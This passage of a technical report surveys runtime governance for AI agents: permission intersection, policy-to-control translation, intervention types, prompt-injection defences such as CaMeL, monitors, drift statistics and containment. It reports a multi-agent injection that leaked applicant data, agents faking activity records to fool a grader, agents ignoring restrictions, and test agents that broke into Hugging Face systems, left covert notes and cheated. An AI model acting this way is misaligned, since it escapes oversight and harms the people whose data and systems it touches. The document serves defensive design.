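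The calculation therefore depends on knowing the whole chain, but only 28% of respondents in the survey that Strata financed could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments. A correct intersection can still lead to a bad decision. A limit of 2,000 euros per payment would have stopped the fraudulent payment of 18,400 euros, but not ten payments of 1,840 euros each, so the system also needs to check the running total.

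### From a written rule to a check

Permissions settle who may do what. Organisations also have rules of other kinds, from laws, standards and their own policies, and most of these are too general for software to apply. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* proposes a method for sorting them, in five steps:

1. Extract the objective from the standard or policy.
2. Rewrite it as a candidate control with seven fields: who acts, what kind of action it is, which resource or outside effect needs protection, under what condition, what decision follows, what evidence remains and who is accountable.
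3. Score how well a check on live actions could enforce it.
4. Assign it to the design of the system, to a check while the agent runs, or to later audit. Ambiguous and high-impact cases go to a person.
5. Name the evidence and the owner.

The paper applies the method to an agent that buys supplies. The agent can search approved catalogues, retrieve contract data, compare quotes, draft purchase orders, message vendors and request approval. One company rule is that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. This rule fills the seven fields as follows: the procurement agent (who) may create a purchase order (action) against a vendor record (resource) if the vendor is on the approved list (condition). The layer allows or denies the order (decision) and keeps a signed record (evidence), and the procurement department is responsible for the rule (owner).

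The company has five requirements in all, which end up in different places:

| Requirement | Suited to a live check? | Where the control goes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | Design: restrict the vendor directory. Live: check the vendor's number before each order | Signed record of the look-up, decision and order |
| A person approves purchases above 5,000 euros | High | Live: hold the order and verify the approver's identity | Approval, requester, time and a log nobody can alter |
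| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design: narrow credentials. Live: authorise specific tools and actions | Permissions issued, accesses and refusals |
| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audit, human review of exceptions | Audit report, explanation template and list of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Live: record the action. Later: store and replay it | Full record of actor, tool calls, results and decisions |

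The design choices make the live checks easier. For example, an approved list is simpler to enforce if the agent was given only procurement tools and narrow credentials. The 5,000-euro threshold is the paper's own example and does not come from any standard.

The ranking requirement is unsuitable for a live check by nearly every criterion the method uses. A live check works best when the layer must prevent the harm before the action, software can observe the relevant facts at that moment, and the rule is precise enough to need little judgement. Checking whether a vendor's number is on a list meets all three criteria. Fairness usually shows only across many rankings, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a fair ranking favours the lowest price, the best delivery record or a new supplier with no record. "Contestable" means that a supplier can challenge the result and get a proper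 review, but the review happens after the ranking exists, and no fact available beforehand can show that it will happen.

A programmer could still write a precise rule, such as one that blocks any ranking in which the same vendor comes first for the fourth time in a row. That rule would penalise a vendor that really was the cheapest four times, and it would pass biased rankings that alternated between two favourites. The paper's "policy fidelity" test is meant to detect cases like this, where a misleading rule of thumb replaces a broad requirement. A layer can usefully check narrower facts, such as whether each ranking comes with an explanation, as long as nobody reports that check as proof of fairness.

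The method is a design proposal that has not been tested empirically, and its criteria leave room for judgement, so two teams might score the same requirement differently. It is useful because it requires them to write down where they disagree, and because it gives them another way to handle requirements that no live check can enforce, instead of turning them into bad rules.

### How registries and rules go wrong

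Registries go out of date because people have a reason to add an agent but rarely one to remove it. In the survey that Token Security financed, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, warns that dormant agents keep their credentials and access. Comparing activity with the registry finds both agents that run without an entry and entries with no activity. When an entry has no activity, the owner should have to renew it or withdraw the agent's credentials, since deleting the entry alone would leave a working agent that nobody can see. Detection tools can also be incomplete. Canale and Soulis admit that an earlier version of their catalogue lacked one of the address ranges used by Anthropic's service.

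Permissions tend to be too broad because copying a person's access is the quickest way to get an agent working. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey in which most respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and most agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The intersection rule does not fix this, because if the employee, the planning agent and the executing agent can all do everything, so can the chain. Somebody has to compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used, and remove the unused ones unless the owner can explain them. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, whom Columbus quotes, says an agent should have no more authority than the person operating it, though most tasks need much less than that.

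Suppose a check blocks all payments to one country, and the person who wrote it has left. If nobody can tell whether it enforces a sanction or reflects an old dispute with a supplier, staff have to keep or remove it without knowing its purpose. The risk grows when a language model derives checks from policy documents, because nobody may have chosen the exact wording. The translation method requires an accountable owner for every control, and a layer can enforce that by refusing to load a rule whose owner field is empty. Blank policy fields led to Google's outage, which is another reason to reject incomplete rules. Which department should own each rule depends on how the organisation divides its duties.

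Approval rules often name an action when they should name its effect. A rule might require approval whenever an agent uses the "create payment" tool for more than 5,000 euros. The agent could still pay that amount without approval by importing a file of payments, setting up a standing order or splitting the sum. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because an agent that cannot finish a task with one tool may try another. The rule also doesn't cover changes to a supplier's bank details, which move no money but redirect every later payment.

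The seven-field format helps here because one field holds the protected resource or outside effect. A better rule would require approval for any action, or series of actions, that sends more than 5,000 euros to one recipient within a week or changes the account that receives the money. That rule would have held the fraudulent payment when the agent edited the supplier's record. Many organisations already base their approval requirements on effects. In the survey Strata financed, 69% required human approval for access to sensitive data, 68% for system changes and 62% for financial transactions. Only 51% required it for granting permissions, although a new permission can undo all the other limits.

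Rules about effects take more work to maintain, because somebody has to record which effects each tool can produce and update the record whenever a tool changes. Such rules also catch more harmless actions, which makes reviewers more likely to rubber-stamp requests. The threshold therefore needs adjusting to the number of requests that reviewers can read. Until somebody has classified a new tool, it is safest to assume that it can produce every effect on the list.

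## Placing the checks and choosing what they can do

A rule that new bank details need approval works only if a program receives the agent's proposed change and can hold it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and argue for deciding whether to allow each tool call when it is made, because the agent's identity, its permissions and the origin of its instructions come together at that point. Tallam also checks the call, adds checks before and after it, and separates the program that decides from the systems that carry out the decision.

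### Tallam's five planes

A single reasoning plane decides. Despite its name, it applies fixed rules and gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. For each proposed action it takes the delegation chain, the agent's plan, the state of the session and the earlier decisions, and it returns six things:

decision = (outcome, network instruction, identity instruction, endpoint instruction, data instruction, evidence record)

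Four enforcement planes then carry out the instructions, mostly with systems that a company already owns:

- The network plane controls which services the agent can reach and how often, through firewalls and rate limits.
- The identity plane issues short-lived credentials that carry only the permissions the decision allows.
- The endpoint plane checks the machine or container on which the action will run.
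- The data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve, and can replace sensitive fields with codes.

For the printing supplier's invoice, the network plane might open a connection only to the payment system, while the identity plane issues a credential that covers one payment and expires in ten minutes. Each plane reports whether it succeeded, and the reports are stored in the same record as the decision.

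### Six interventions

Many existing checks have a short list of answers. The permission check in *Agentao* (2026), a software framework for running agents, can allow an action, ask for confirmation or deny it. Tallam defines six interventions, which the invoice agent and its colleagues can illustrate:

| Intervention | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until a condition resolves or a time limit passes | A payment waits while the layer rechecks the delegation chain |
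| Escalate | A person or a system with more authority decides | The head of accounts payable confirms a new bank account |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | An agent that has read a confidential file loses the right to email outsiders |
| Modify | The layer rewrites the action before it takes effect | A request for customers' names returns codes instead |
| Defer | The action goes ahead once a condition holds | A payment waits for a security check on the agent's machine |
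| Roll back | The layer returns to an earlier checkpoint and reverses what it can | The supplier's old bank details go back into the record |

Refusal is missing from the list because Tallam treats it as a pause that never ends. By Tallam's definitions, a paused action resumes when its time limit passes, whereas a deferred action goes back for a new decision. A payment should therefore never have a pause with a time limit.

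Modifying an action works well for details that the agent does not need, such as real names, but badly for amounts. If a layer cut a payment of 18,400 euros to the permitted 2,000, most of the invoice would go unpaid even though nobody had decided to make a partial payment.

Rolling back an action requires the most support from the surrounding software. Tallam borrows the saga pattern from database engineering, which pairs each step of a long process with a second step that compensates for it. Restoring a supplier's old account number is easy, but a bank may not be able to recall a transfer, and nobody can unsend an email. Tallam therefore proposes classifying actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. Even when an action is reversible, undoing it can overwrite changes that other agents have made to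 the same records.

Any intervention that delays an action adds the risk that the facts will change in the meantime. Suppose a manager approves a payment at nine, the supplier reports at ten that someone has broken into its mailbox, and the payment goes out at eleven under the original approval. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each approval to the facts behind it, cancelling it when a logged event changes those facts, and checking again just before the action. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the replay shows that the mechanism works as specified but not that it beats other designs.

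### One action from plan to record

Tallam identifies seven mediation points, the moments in an agent's work when the layer can check and intervene, and traces an ordinary task through them. In the example, a user asks an agent to summarise a quarterly report and save the summary in a private draft folder.

1. **Plan formation.** The agent proposes to retrieve the report, summarise it and write the draft. One rule forbids any plan that reads finance documents and writes to a folder outsiders can open. The draft folder is private, so the layer allows the plan.
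2. **Context retrieval.** The data plane limits the search to finance documents the user may read, before any of them reach the agent.
3. **Tool selection.** The agent chooses the document reader. The layer narrows its permissions, removing the right to write to external locations for the rest of the session, and the identity plane issues new credentials to match.
4. **Argument generation.** The agent specifies the document and the fields it wants. The layer modifies the request so that personal details arrive as codes.
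5. **Action commit.** The layer saves a checkpoint, the enforcement planes apply their instructions, and the call goes out.
6. **Output return.** The layer checks that the returned report is within scope and that the codes are in place. Then the agent reads it.
7. **Audit emission.** The layer seals a record of the delegation chain, the rules it applied, its decisions and what each plane did.

The layer intervened twice in this story, although there was no attacker. Most of its interventions in daily use would probably be like these, small restrictions that let the work continue.

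Tallam considers plan formation the most valuable point for a check, because the layer can judge all the steps together before any of them is carried out. A check there would not have been enough to stop the invoice fraud, because the agent formed its first plan before it read the fraudster's email, and "find the invoice and pay it" is a reasonable plan. The new account number would have appeared only in a revised plan or in the tool call that changed the supplier's record.

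Few agent platforms let outside software inspect a plan, but all of them expose the action commit, because the tool call leaves the agent there. Tallam therefore suggests checking the action commit first, then adding retrieval, tool selection and arguments as the platform allows, and leaving plans until last. A layer that checks only the action commit can still keep a history of the session, and it needed only that history to hold the fraudulent payment.

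### One central decision or several separate ones

In most companies the firewall, identity system, device manager and data filter each make their own decisions. All four could approve the fraudulent payment without error, since the connection is permitted, the credential is valid, the machine is healthy and the message contains no secrets. Tallam argues that separate decisions are unsound for agents because none of these systems has the whole plan or delegation chain.

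An experiment with several agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument. The paper studies CaMeL, a defence against attackers who hide instructions in something an agent will read (prompt injection). Under CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted content, so a hidden instruction cannot add a step to the program.

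The researchers gave this protection to each of three agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their programs, but the coordinator included the summary, with the hidden instruction still in it, in its message to the notification agent. Although every agent followed its own security rule, the notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email.

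The remedy was to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the researchers' multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. An attacker who knows about the gap left by protecting each agent separately can target it. The remedy left each agent with its own controls. This is evidence that information about where data came from must travel with the data. A central decision point makes that easier but isn't the only way to do it.

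*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, which combines judgements from three separate authorities. The first is the agent's delegated permission. The second is a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, on matters such as when a person must review an action. The third is a statement from the website or service that will receive the action, declaring what the action changes and whether it is reversible. AgentBound applies the strictest of the three verdicts, together with all the conditions attached to any of them. In one example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but its owner's rules require review, so the campaign waits until a person has reviewed it.

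Unlike Tallam's design, AgentBound uses the receiving service's information about its own actions and handles agents that run on a schedule with no user present. Such an agent holds a long-term authorisation, which is not enough on its own to let it act. Each run also gets a short-lived permission tied to the owner's latest rules, so a rule change applies from the next run. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results.

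Tallam's rules are deterministic, so if an attacker takes over the central decision point, an auditor can rerun old decisions and find any that differ from the records. This reveals the takeover only afterwards, and only if the attacker could not tamper with the records.

### Blocking or allowing when something fails

When a layer cannot check an action, it can either block it ("fail closed") or let it through ("fail open"). Tallam's default is to fail closed, so an action does not proceed if an enforcement plane that must confirm it cannot carry out its instruction. For less sensitive actions, a policy may let a plane finish its part after the action proceeds, with a rollback if the plane fails.

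An organisation should decide for each kind of action whether to allow or block it when a check is unavailable, since neither default suits every action. A search of a public catalogue can continue through an outage, while a payment to a new account should wait. Blocking can also do harm, for example when it stops an agent from alerting an engineer to a fault.

A control can also fail because its rules are wrong, particularly when a language model writes them. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested four defences in which the agent's own model writes the security rules or the program that code then enforces. It used 15 open-weight models, most of them small. In Progent, the model writes a list of permitted actions, and its mistakes let through 676 of 13,935 attacks. Only one model let none through, and larger models did not write safer lists. In CaMeL, the model writes the program to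 run, and mistakes mostly stopped the work instead. Only 20 attacks succeeded, but on one model 68% of the programs would not run.

CapLite avoids the problem by taking its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before the agent reads any outside content, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change anything. It then permits such an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials. This rule would have caught the invoice fraud, because the employee never mentioned an account number. It would also require confirmation of every honest payment whose account number the agent had to look up.

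### Checking before the action and watching from outside

The checks described so far all stand in the agent's path, where a capable agent may learn to expect them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, cite a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which agents believed that a grader would read their activity records. The agents developed ways to make a record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of those examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio propose a design that combines checks before an action with a monitor the agent cannot reach.

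Before the agent takes a consequential action, an independent supervisory model estimates the action's effects. Separate verifiers and ordinary software checks determine whether the agent has authority, whether the target is correct and whether conditions are still as expected. The harness, the software that gives the agent its tools and connections, then permits the action, adds restrictions, requests a new plan, refers the decision to a person or switches to a safe alternative.

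Suppose the agent proposes to install a software patch. The supervisory model estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, to interrupt an essential service and to open a new security hole. The harness compares these estimates with limits that people set beforehand.

For the supervisory role, Lu and Bengio suggest the Scientist AI Predictor, a model that makes predictions but pursues no goals in the world. Its training rewards it for estimating what the evidence supports, never for the effects of its predictions, so it should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. The training data also record claims as statements somebody made, so the fraudster's email would be evidence that somebody said the supplier had changed banks, but would leave open whether the supplier had.

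The outside monitor receives copies of the agent's actions, tool calls and network traffic through a one-way channel. It does not query the agent, change its inputs or write anything to storage the agent can read, and it reports to a person or a separate control system. This should make the monitor harder for the agent to detect. But the monitor cannot stop anything itself, so a payment may have gone through by the time somebody reads its report. It works better against slow or concealed harm than against single irreversible actions.

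Lu and Bengio also leave open what counts as the supervised system, which may be a bare model or an agent with its own tools and safeguards. That system and the checks around it can together become one component of a larger system with its own checks. For example, a company could supervise a vendor's agent and its guardrails as a single component. The design is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment with it. A large supervisory model also fails Anderson's size requirement.

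Tests on simulated robots offer some evidence that checking an action while it runs catches problems that checking it beforehand misses. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomised trials and found that several methods were equally good at filtering out forbidden actions in advance. When conditions drifted after a permitted action had begun, only their own system, which kept monitoring, detected any violations. It detected 61.3% of them and reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Filters that run only before an action miss these violations almost by definition, so it is more informative that continuous monitoring still missed 38.7%.

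In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) propose a Controllable AI System that adds restrictions that stay in force after an intervention, through later steps, changes of tool and delegation to other agents. It also translates broad safety requirements into conditions software can enforce. To show the need for it, they gave 900 high-risk tasks to an agent built on GPT-5.2, which continued despite a restriction or stop condition in 63% of them. Two sets of safety add-ons lowered the rate only to 58% and 59%. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal another way. These results are a good argument against relying on the agent to restrain itself, but they do not test the Controllable AI System, which Li and colleagues describe as a design target.

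### The cost in time

Tallam measured a reference implementation of the reasoning plane with 32 rules and 20,000 repetitions. The average decision took between about 5 and 15 microseconds, depending on the length of the delegation chain, and 99% of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. A one-link chain took 11.0 microseconds and a four-link chain took 4.9, so some of the variation is probably noise. An agent's action usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, so the decision itself adds almost no delay.

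The implementation also calculated the effective permissions correctly for all 5,000 random delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the delegator lacked. But it simulated the agent and the four enforcement planes rather than running real ones. In a real system, issuing a credential takes tens of milliseconds and classifying individual records can take seconds. Nobody has yet tested the full architecture on live agents.

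Running the decision point as a separate service adds more delay than the decision itself. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) measured an average of 10.4 milliseconds for such a service and 19.9 at the 99th percentile, which is still negligible beside a model's response time. Adding a second language model, however, can be expensive. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two defences that call a guard model around every tool interaction roughly quadrupled the number of tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. Surapani and colleagues warn that the usual ways to save time, such as reusing earlier decisions, checking calls in batches and skipping low-stakes ones, all leave gaps.

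### The cost in unfinished work

Strict control also prevents some legitimate work. The figure Tallam gives comes from an early test of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Newer measurements vary much more:

| Control | Agents and test | Tasks completed without it | With it | Source |
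|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, older figure | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | Tallam |
| CaMeL on each agent | GPT-5.5, multi-agent version of AgentDojo | 86.6% | 73.2% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | GPT-5.5, same test | 86.6% | 66.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL on each agent | GPT-5.5, industrial maintenance tasks | 87.5% | 82.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
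| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | GPT-5.5, same tasks | 87.5% | 79.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL | 15 open-weight models, AgentDojo | 59.4% | 24.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| CapLite | The same 15 models, AgentDojo | 59.4% | 28.1% | Xu and colleagues |

The seven-point loss is therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss tends to shrink as models improve, which fits the large losses among small models. They also ran CaMeL without its optional rules about where data may go, and a company that needs such rules may see a larger loss.

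Narrower checks tend to interfere less with harmless tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on individual tool calls, which lowered the success rate on harmless runs by 8.3 percentage points, or four of 48 runs. Removing tools for a whole task, a cruder method in the same comparison, lowered it by 20.8 points because it took away tools that the task needed, and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed.

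Human approval recovers part of the lost performance, but somebody has to read the requests. The delegation limits in *Bounded Agents* lowered performance by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could grant it. *ClawGuard* (2026), another system that checks tool calls, kept 87.4% of an agent's original performance with no approvals and 95.1% with up to three per task.

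Badly fitted rules waste that attention. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on AgentDojo but also 29.3% of harmless runs. *VeriWeave Govern*'s decisions matched those of human reviewers in 80% of cases and were stricter in 30 cases. The paper recommends writing more specific rules and supplying better evidence, so that the layer can release low-risk cases by itself without loosening the rules for the rest.

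### Hooks, rule languages and words

The control layer depends on the agent platform for hooks, the places where outside software can inspect a step and interrupt it. If a platform exposes only the action commit, the layer has just one of Tallam's seven points and cannot create the other six. A buyer should ask the vendor which points its product exposes before signing the contract. An agent can also bypass a hook if it holds a password that lets it reach the payment system by another route.

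No existing policy language can express everything Tallam's reasoning plane needs. The language would have to overcome the limits of ordinary permission software, such as its lack of memory and its yes-or-no answers, and produce separate instructions for the four enforcement planes. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial solution, with rules that express permissions, prohibitions and obligations and apply to messages between agents as well as tool calls. Decisions take under 10 milliseconds. However, policies in a richer language are harder to check for mistakes and harder for a security team to write.

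Finally, the layer controls an agent's actions, but not the model's conclusions or, in most cases, its text output. If the invoice agent misreads a contract and tells the employee that the printer has overcharged, it has made no forbidden tool call. The employee may then refuse to pay a correct bill, and the layer's complete record will show only permitted actions.

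## Watching many agents and long sequences of actions

Somebody has to examine whole runs, compare many agents and follow their behaviour for weeks to find the problems that checks on single actions miss. This requires a layer that collects records from all the agents, and those records can reveal a lot about staff and customers.

### Rules about a whole sequence

A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions in a task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the rules that a monitor might apply to a trajectory into four classes, which the invoice agent can illustrate:

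| Class of rule | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | No payment above 20,000 euros | The proposed payment |
| Earlier data | No payment to an account number that came from an email | The origin of each value |
| Earlier data within a time limit | Hold a payment if the bank details changed in the past 60 days | Dated records that outlast the session |
| Meaning of text | No misleading messages to suppliers | A judgement about language |

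The third rule would hold the fraudulent payment even if the fraudster had persuaded a clerk to change the details a month earlier, as long as the supplier database sends the layer a record of clerks' edits. Formal rules cannot cover the fourth class, so a person or a language model has to judge it.

Some checks can wait until the run is over. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a system writes a ledger of each trajectory once, without seeing any policy, and later checks the ledger against many policies. A company that adopts a rule in June could then check ledgers from that spring for breaches. But a ledger may omit a detail that the new rule depends on.

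A trajectory can also pass through several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisers' and traders' information separate. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply contains information related to the deal. The advisory agent now holds information from both sides, although neither agent broke a rule. To detect this, the monitor has to join the two agents' records, which is much easier if every delegated task carries the same identifier.

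Some monitors learn normal behaviour from past runs, which saves the work of writing rules. But *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such monitors are not based on the organisation's policies, so they can miss a prohibited sequence that did not occur in those runs. They may also classify a breach as normal if agents have always committed it.

### What to measure across agents

A population-level monitor measures the combined behaviour of many agents. The main measurements need different data:

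| Measurement | Warning sign | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gaps | One group of customers gets fewer approvals | Decisions from all agents, with each customer's group |
| Approaches to a permission limit | An agent with a 2,000-euro limit keeps proposing payments of 1,990 | All requests, including refused ones, and the limit at the time |
| Shared dependencies | Many agents come to rely on one model or data source | An up-to-date dependency graph with versions |
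| Unexpected communication | Agents that should work separately exchange information | Reads and writes in every shared service |
| Drift | The mix of actions moves away from what the company expects | Counts of actions and a fixed baseline |

An agent may repeatedly come close to a limit only because the limit is too low for its work, so the pattern should be reviewed before any penalty is imposed. For agents that work together, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds lost messages, conflicting instructions and handoffs that time out, because joint behaviour can drift even when no single agent's behaviour does.

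Unexpected communication is particularly hard to measure because agents can use channels that nobody built for communication. In July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Greenblatt works, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

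One OpenAI team had already observed the notes and some forbidden internet access in May, and a security alarm led responders to the same activity in June, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise its significance. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A monitor that only counted messages would not have detected this change. OpenAI is now developing escalation triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents.

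The incident also suggests a simpler measurement, which is to count the tasks that agents cannot complete. According to Redwood Research, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Vaid found that in programming teams, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though no cheat was in view. None of the agents that saw an empty record cheated. A cluster of failed tasks may therefore be an early warning of cheating, and most companies already have the data to detect one.

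### A statistic for drift

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* proposes a single number, M₂, for how closely a population of agents behaves as expected:

M₂ = 1 − D_JS(P_observed(t) ‖ P_expected) / log 2

- P_observed(t) is the share of decisions that fall into each category during period t.
- P_expected is the share that the institution expects in each category, according to a reference model that it fixes in advance.
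- D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2 if they have no category in common.
- log is the natural logarithm, so log 2 is about 0.693. Dividing by it keeps M₂ between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (a perfect match).

To calculate D_JS, take the average m of the observed share p and the expected share q in each category, then add up over all categories:

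D_JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Suppose a lender expects its agents to approve half of all applications, and they approve 80%. The observed shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the expected shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and the averages are 0.65 and 0.35. The first sum is 0.8 log(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.35) = 0.054, and the second is 0.5 log(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.35) = 0.047. D_JS is the average of the two sums, about 0.051, so M₂ = 1 − 0.051/0.693, or about 0.93.

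A rise in the share of loans approved from 50% to 80% gives a value of 0.93, which looks reassuring even though the system approves 30 percentage points too many loans. A rise to 55% would give 0.998, and a fall to 20% would also give 0.93. The lender therefore has to set its alarm threshold from the normal variation in its own data, and somebody has to look at the shares to see what changed.

M₂ can also miss changes in how agents treat different groups. Suppose the applicants form two groups of equal size, and the agents start approving 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The overall approval rate is still half, so M₂ calculated on totals stays at 1. If the lender uses four categories, one for each combination of group and decision, M₂ falls to 0.93. But the lender has to choose those categories beforehand and know which group each applicant belongs to. The Santander researchers acknowledge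 that M₂ can miss harms that leave the measured shares unchanged. It can also react to harmless changes, and a baseline copied from biased past decisions would make continued bias look like a perfect match.

### The second ARIA simulation

The researchers compared M₂ with a monitor that tracked only how often a prohibited action occurred. They simulated 200 episodes of 300 steps, half of them with drift, and sampled 400 decisions at each step. Each decision fell into one of eight categories, one of which was prohibited. They set each alarm to trigger in no more than 5% of clean episodes. M₂'s alarm triggered a median of 65 steps before the prohibited share of decisions reached the violation threshold of 10%, compared with 12 steps for the other monitor.

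M₂ has an advantage in the simulation because the drift happens in two phases. For the first 70 steps, the agents change only how often they choose each permitted action. M₂ covers all eight categories and can react at once, while the other monitor has nothing to detect until the second phase, when the prohibited action becomes more common. Most of the 65-step warning therefore comes from the first phase, which the researchers built into the simulation. If agents moved straight to the prohibited action, M₂ would lose most of this advantage. Both monitors eventually separated drifting episodes from clean ones perfectly. The researchers have not yet compared M₂ with simpler drift tests on real agents.

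### Drift behind steady results

An agent's results can stay the same while its reasons change. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of a credit agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but for new reasons, which an attacker might exploit. The paper's monitor turns the agent's written reasoning into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and measures the angle between the average vector for recent runs and the average for a baseline of approved earlier runs. For the riskiest agents, the baseline needs at least 500 runs, and people must have judged the reasoning acceptable in at least a tenth of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so they treat a large shift as a reason to investigate.

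Their work also shows how easily a poor threshold can ruin a monitor. One common method sets the threshold by splitting the 500 baseline runs into halves and measuring the normal difference between them. But the monitor compares all 500 runs with only the latest 100, and an average of 100 runs is noisier. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the monitor's comparison. The threshold was therefore too low, and in a simulation the monitor flagged about 90% of normal high-risk agents, although the target was 5%. Resampling with the correct sample sizes fixed the problem. The simulation also detected drifting agents perfectly, but it used artificial vectors and large shifts, so this is weak evidence about real agents.

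A monitor also has to run long enough to detect drift. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a simulation of 847 workflows in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions, which a short release test might never reach. An update to the underlying model makes the old baseline useless, so Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend every affected agent until it passes its tests again. If all of a company's agents use one provider's model, a single update could stop them all at once.

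### Containment in steps

Containment means reducing what an agent may do. ARIA proposes four steps, which a lender might apply as follows when the gap in approval rates grows:

1. **Closer watching.** The layer samples more decisions and alerts a person, while the agents continue to work.
2. **Reduced authority.** The agents can still approve loans but must send every refusal to a person.
3. **Sandbox.** The agents work on copies of applications, and staff make the real decisions.
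4. **Shutdown.** The agents stop, staff take over open applications, and the layer withdraws the agents' credentials.

Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest a rule for choosing between mild and severe steps. If the drift score is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while it keeps working. A higher score, or a flag that stays open too long, puts the agent in quarantine. Most false alarms therefore lead to a review rather than quarantine. With a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly checks on 200 healthy agents would produce about ten false alarms a week for people to review.

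In their design, quarantining a failed agent also blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. For example, if a company quarantined the onboarding agent that records suppliers' bank details, the agent that pays invoices would also stop. That is sensible if the details may be wrong, but a false alarm about an agent that many others depend on could halt a large part of the business.

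Stopping an agent does not remove what it has already left in shared memory, so the containment measures in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) include freezing suspect memory and blocking its retrieval. Adding a correction may not be enough. When Vaid added a line to the shared record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%.

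### Moving up and down the autonomy levels

Containment takes authority away quickly, while ARIA's five autonomy levels govern how an agent gains it:

| Level | Name | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Supervised | A person reviews every output before it takes effect |
| L1 | Assisted | The agent proposes and explains, and a person approves within a set time |
| L2 | Monitored | The agent acts within tight limits under live monitoring, and cases that reach a limit go to a person |
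| L3 | Delegated | The agent acts within broad limits, with periodic human audits |
| L4 | Autonomous | People review exceptions and audit afterwards, only in well-understood areas with little risk of catastrophe |

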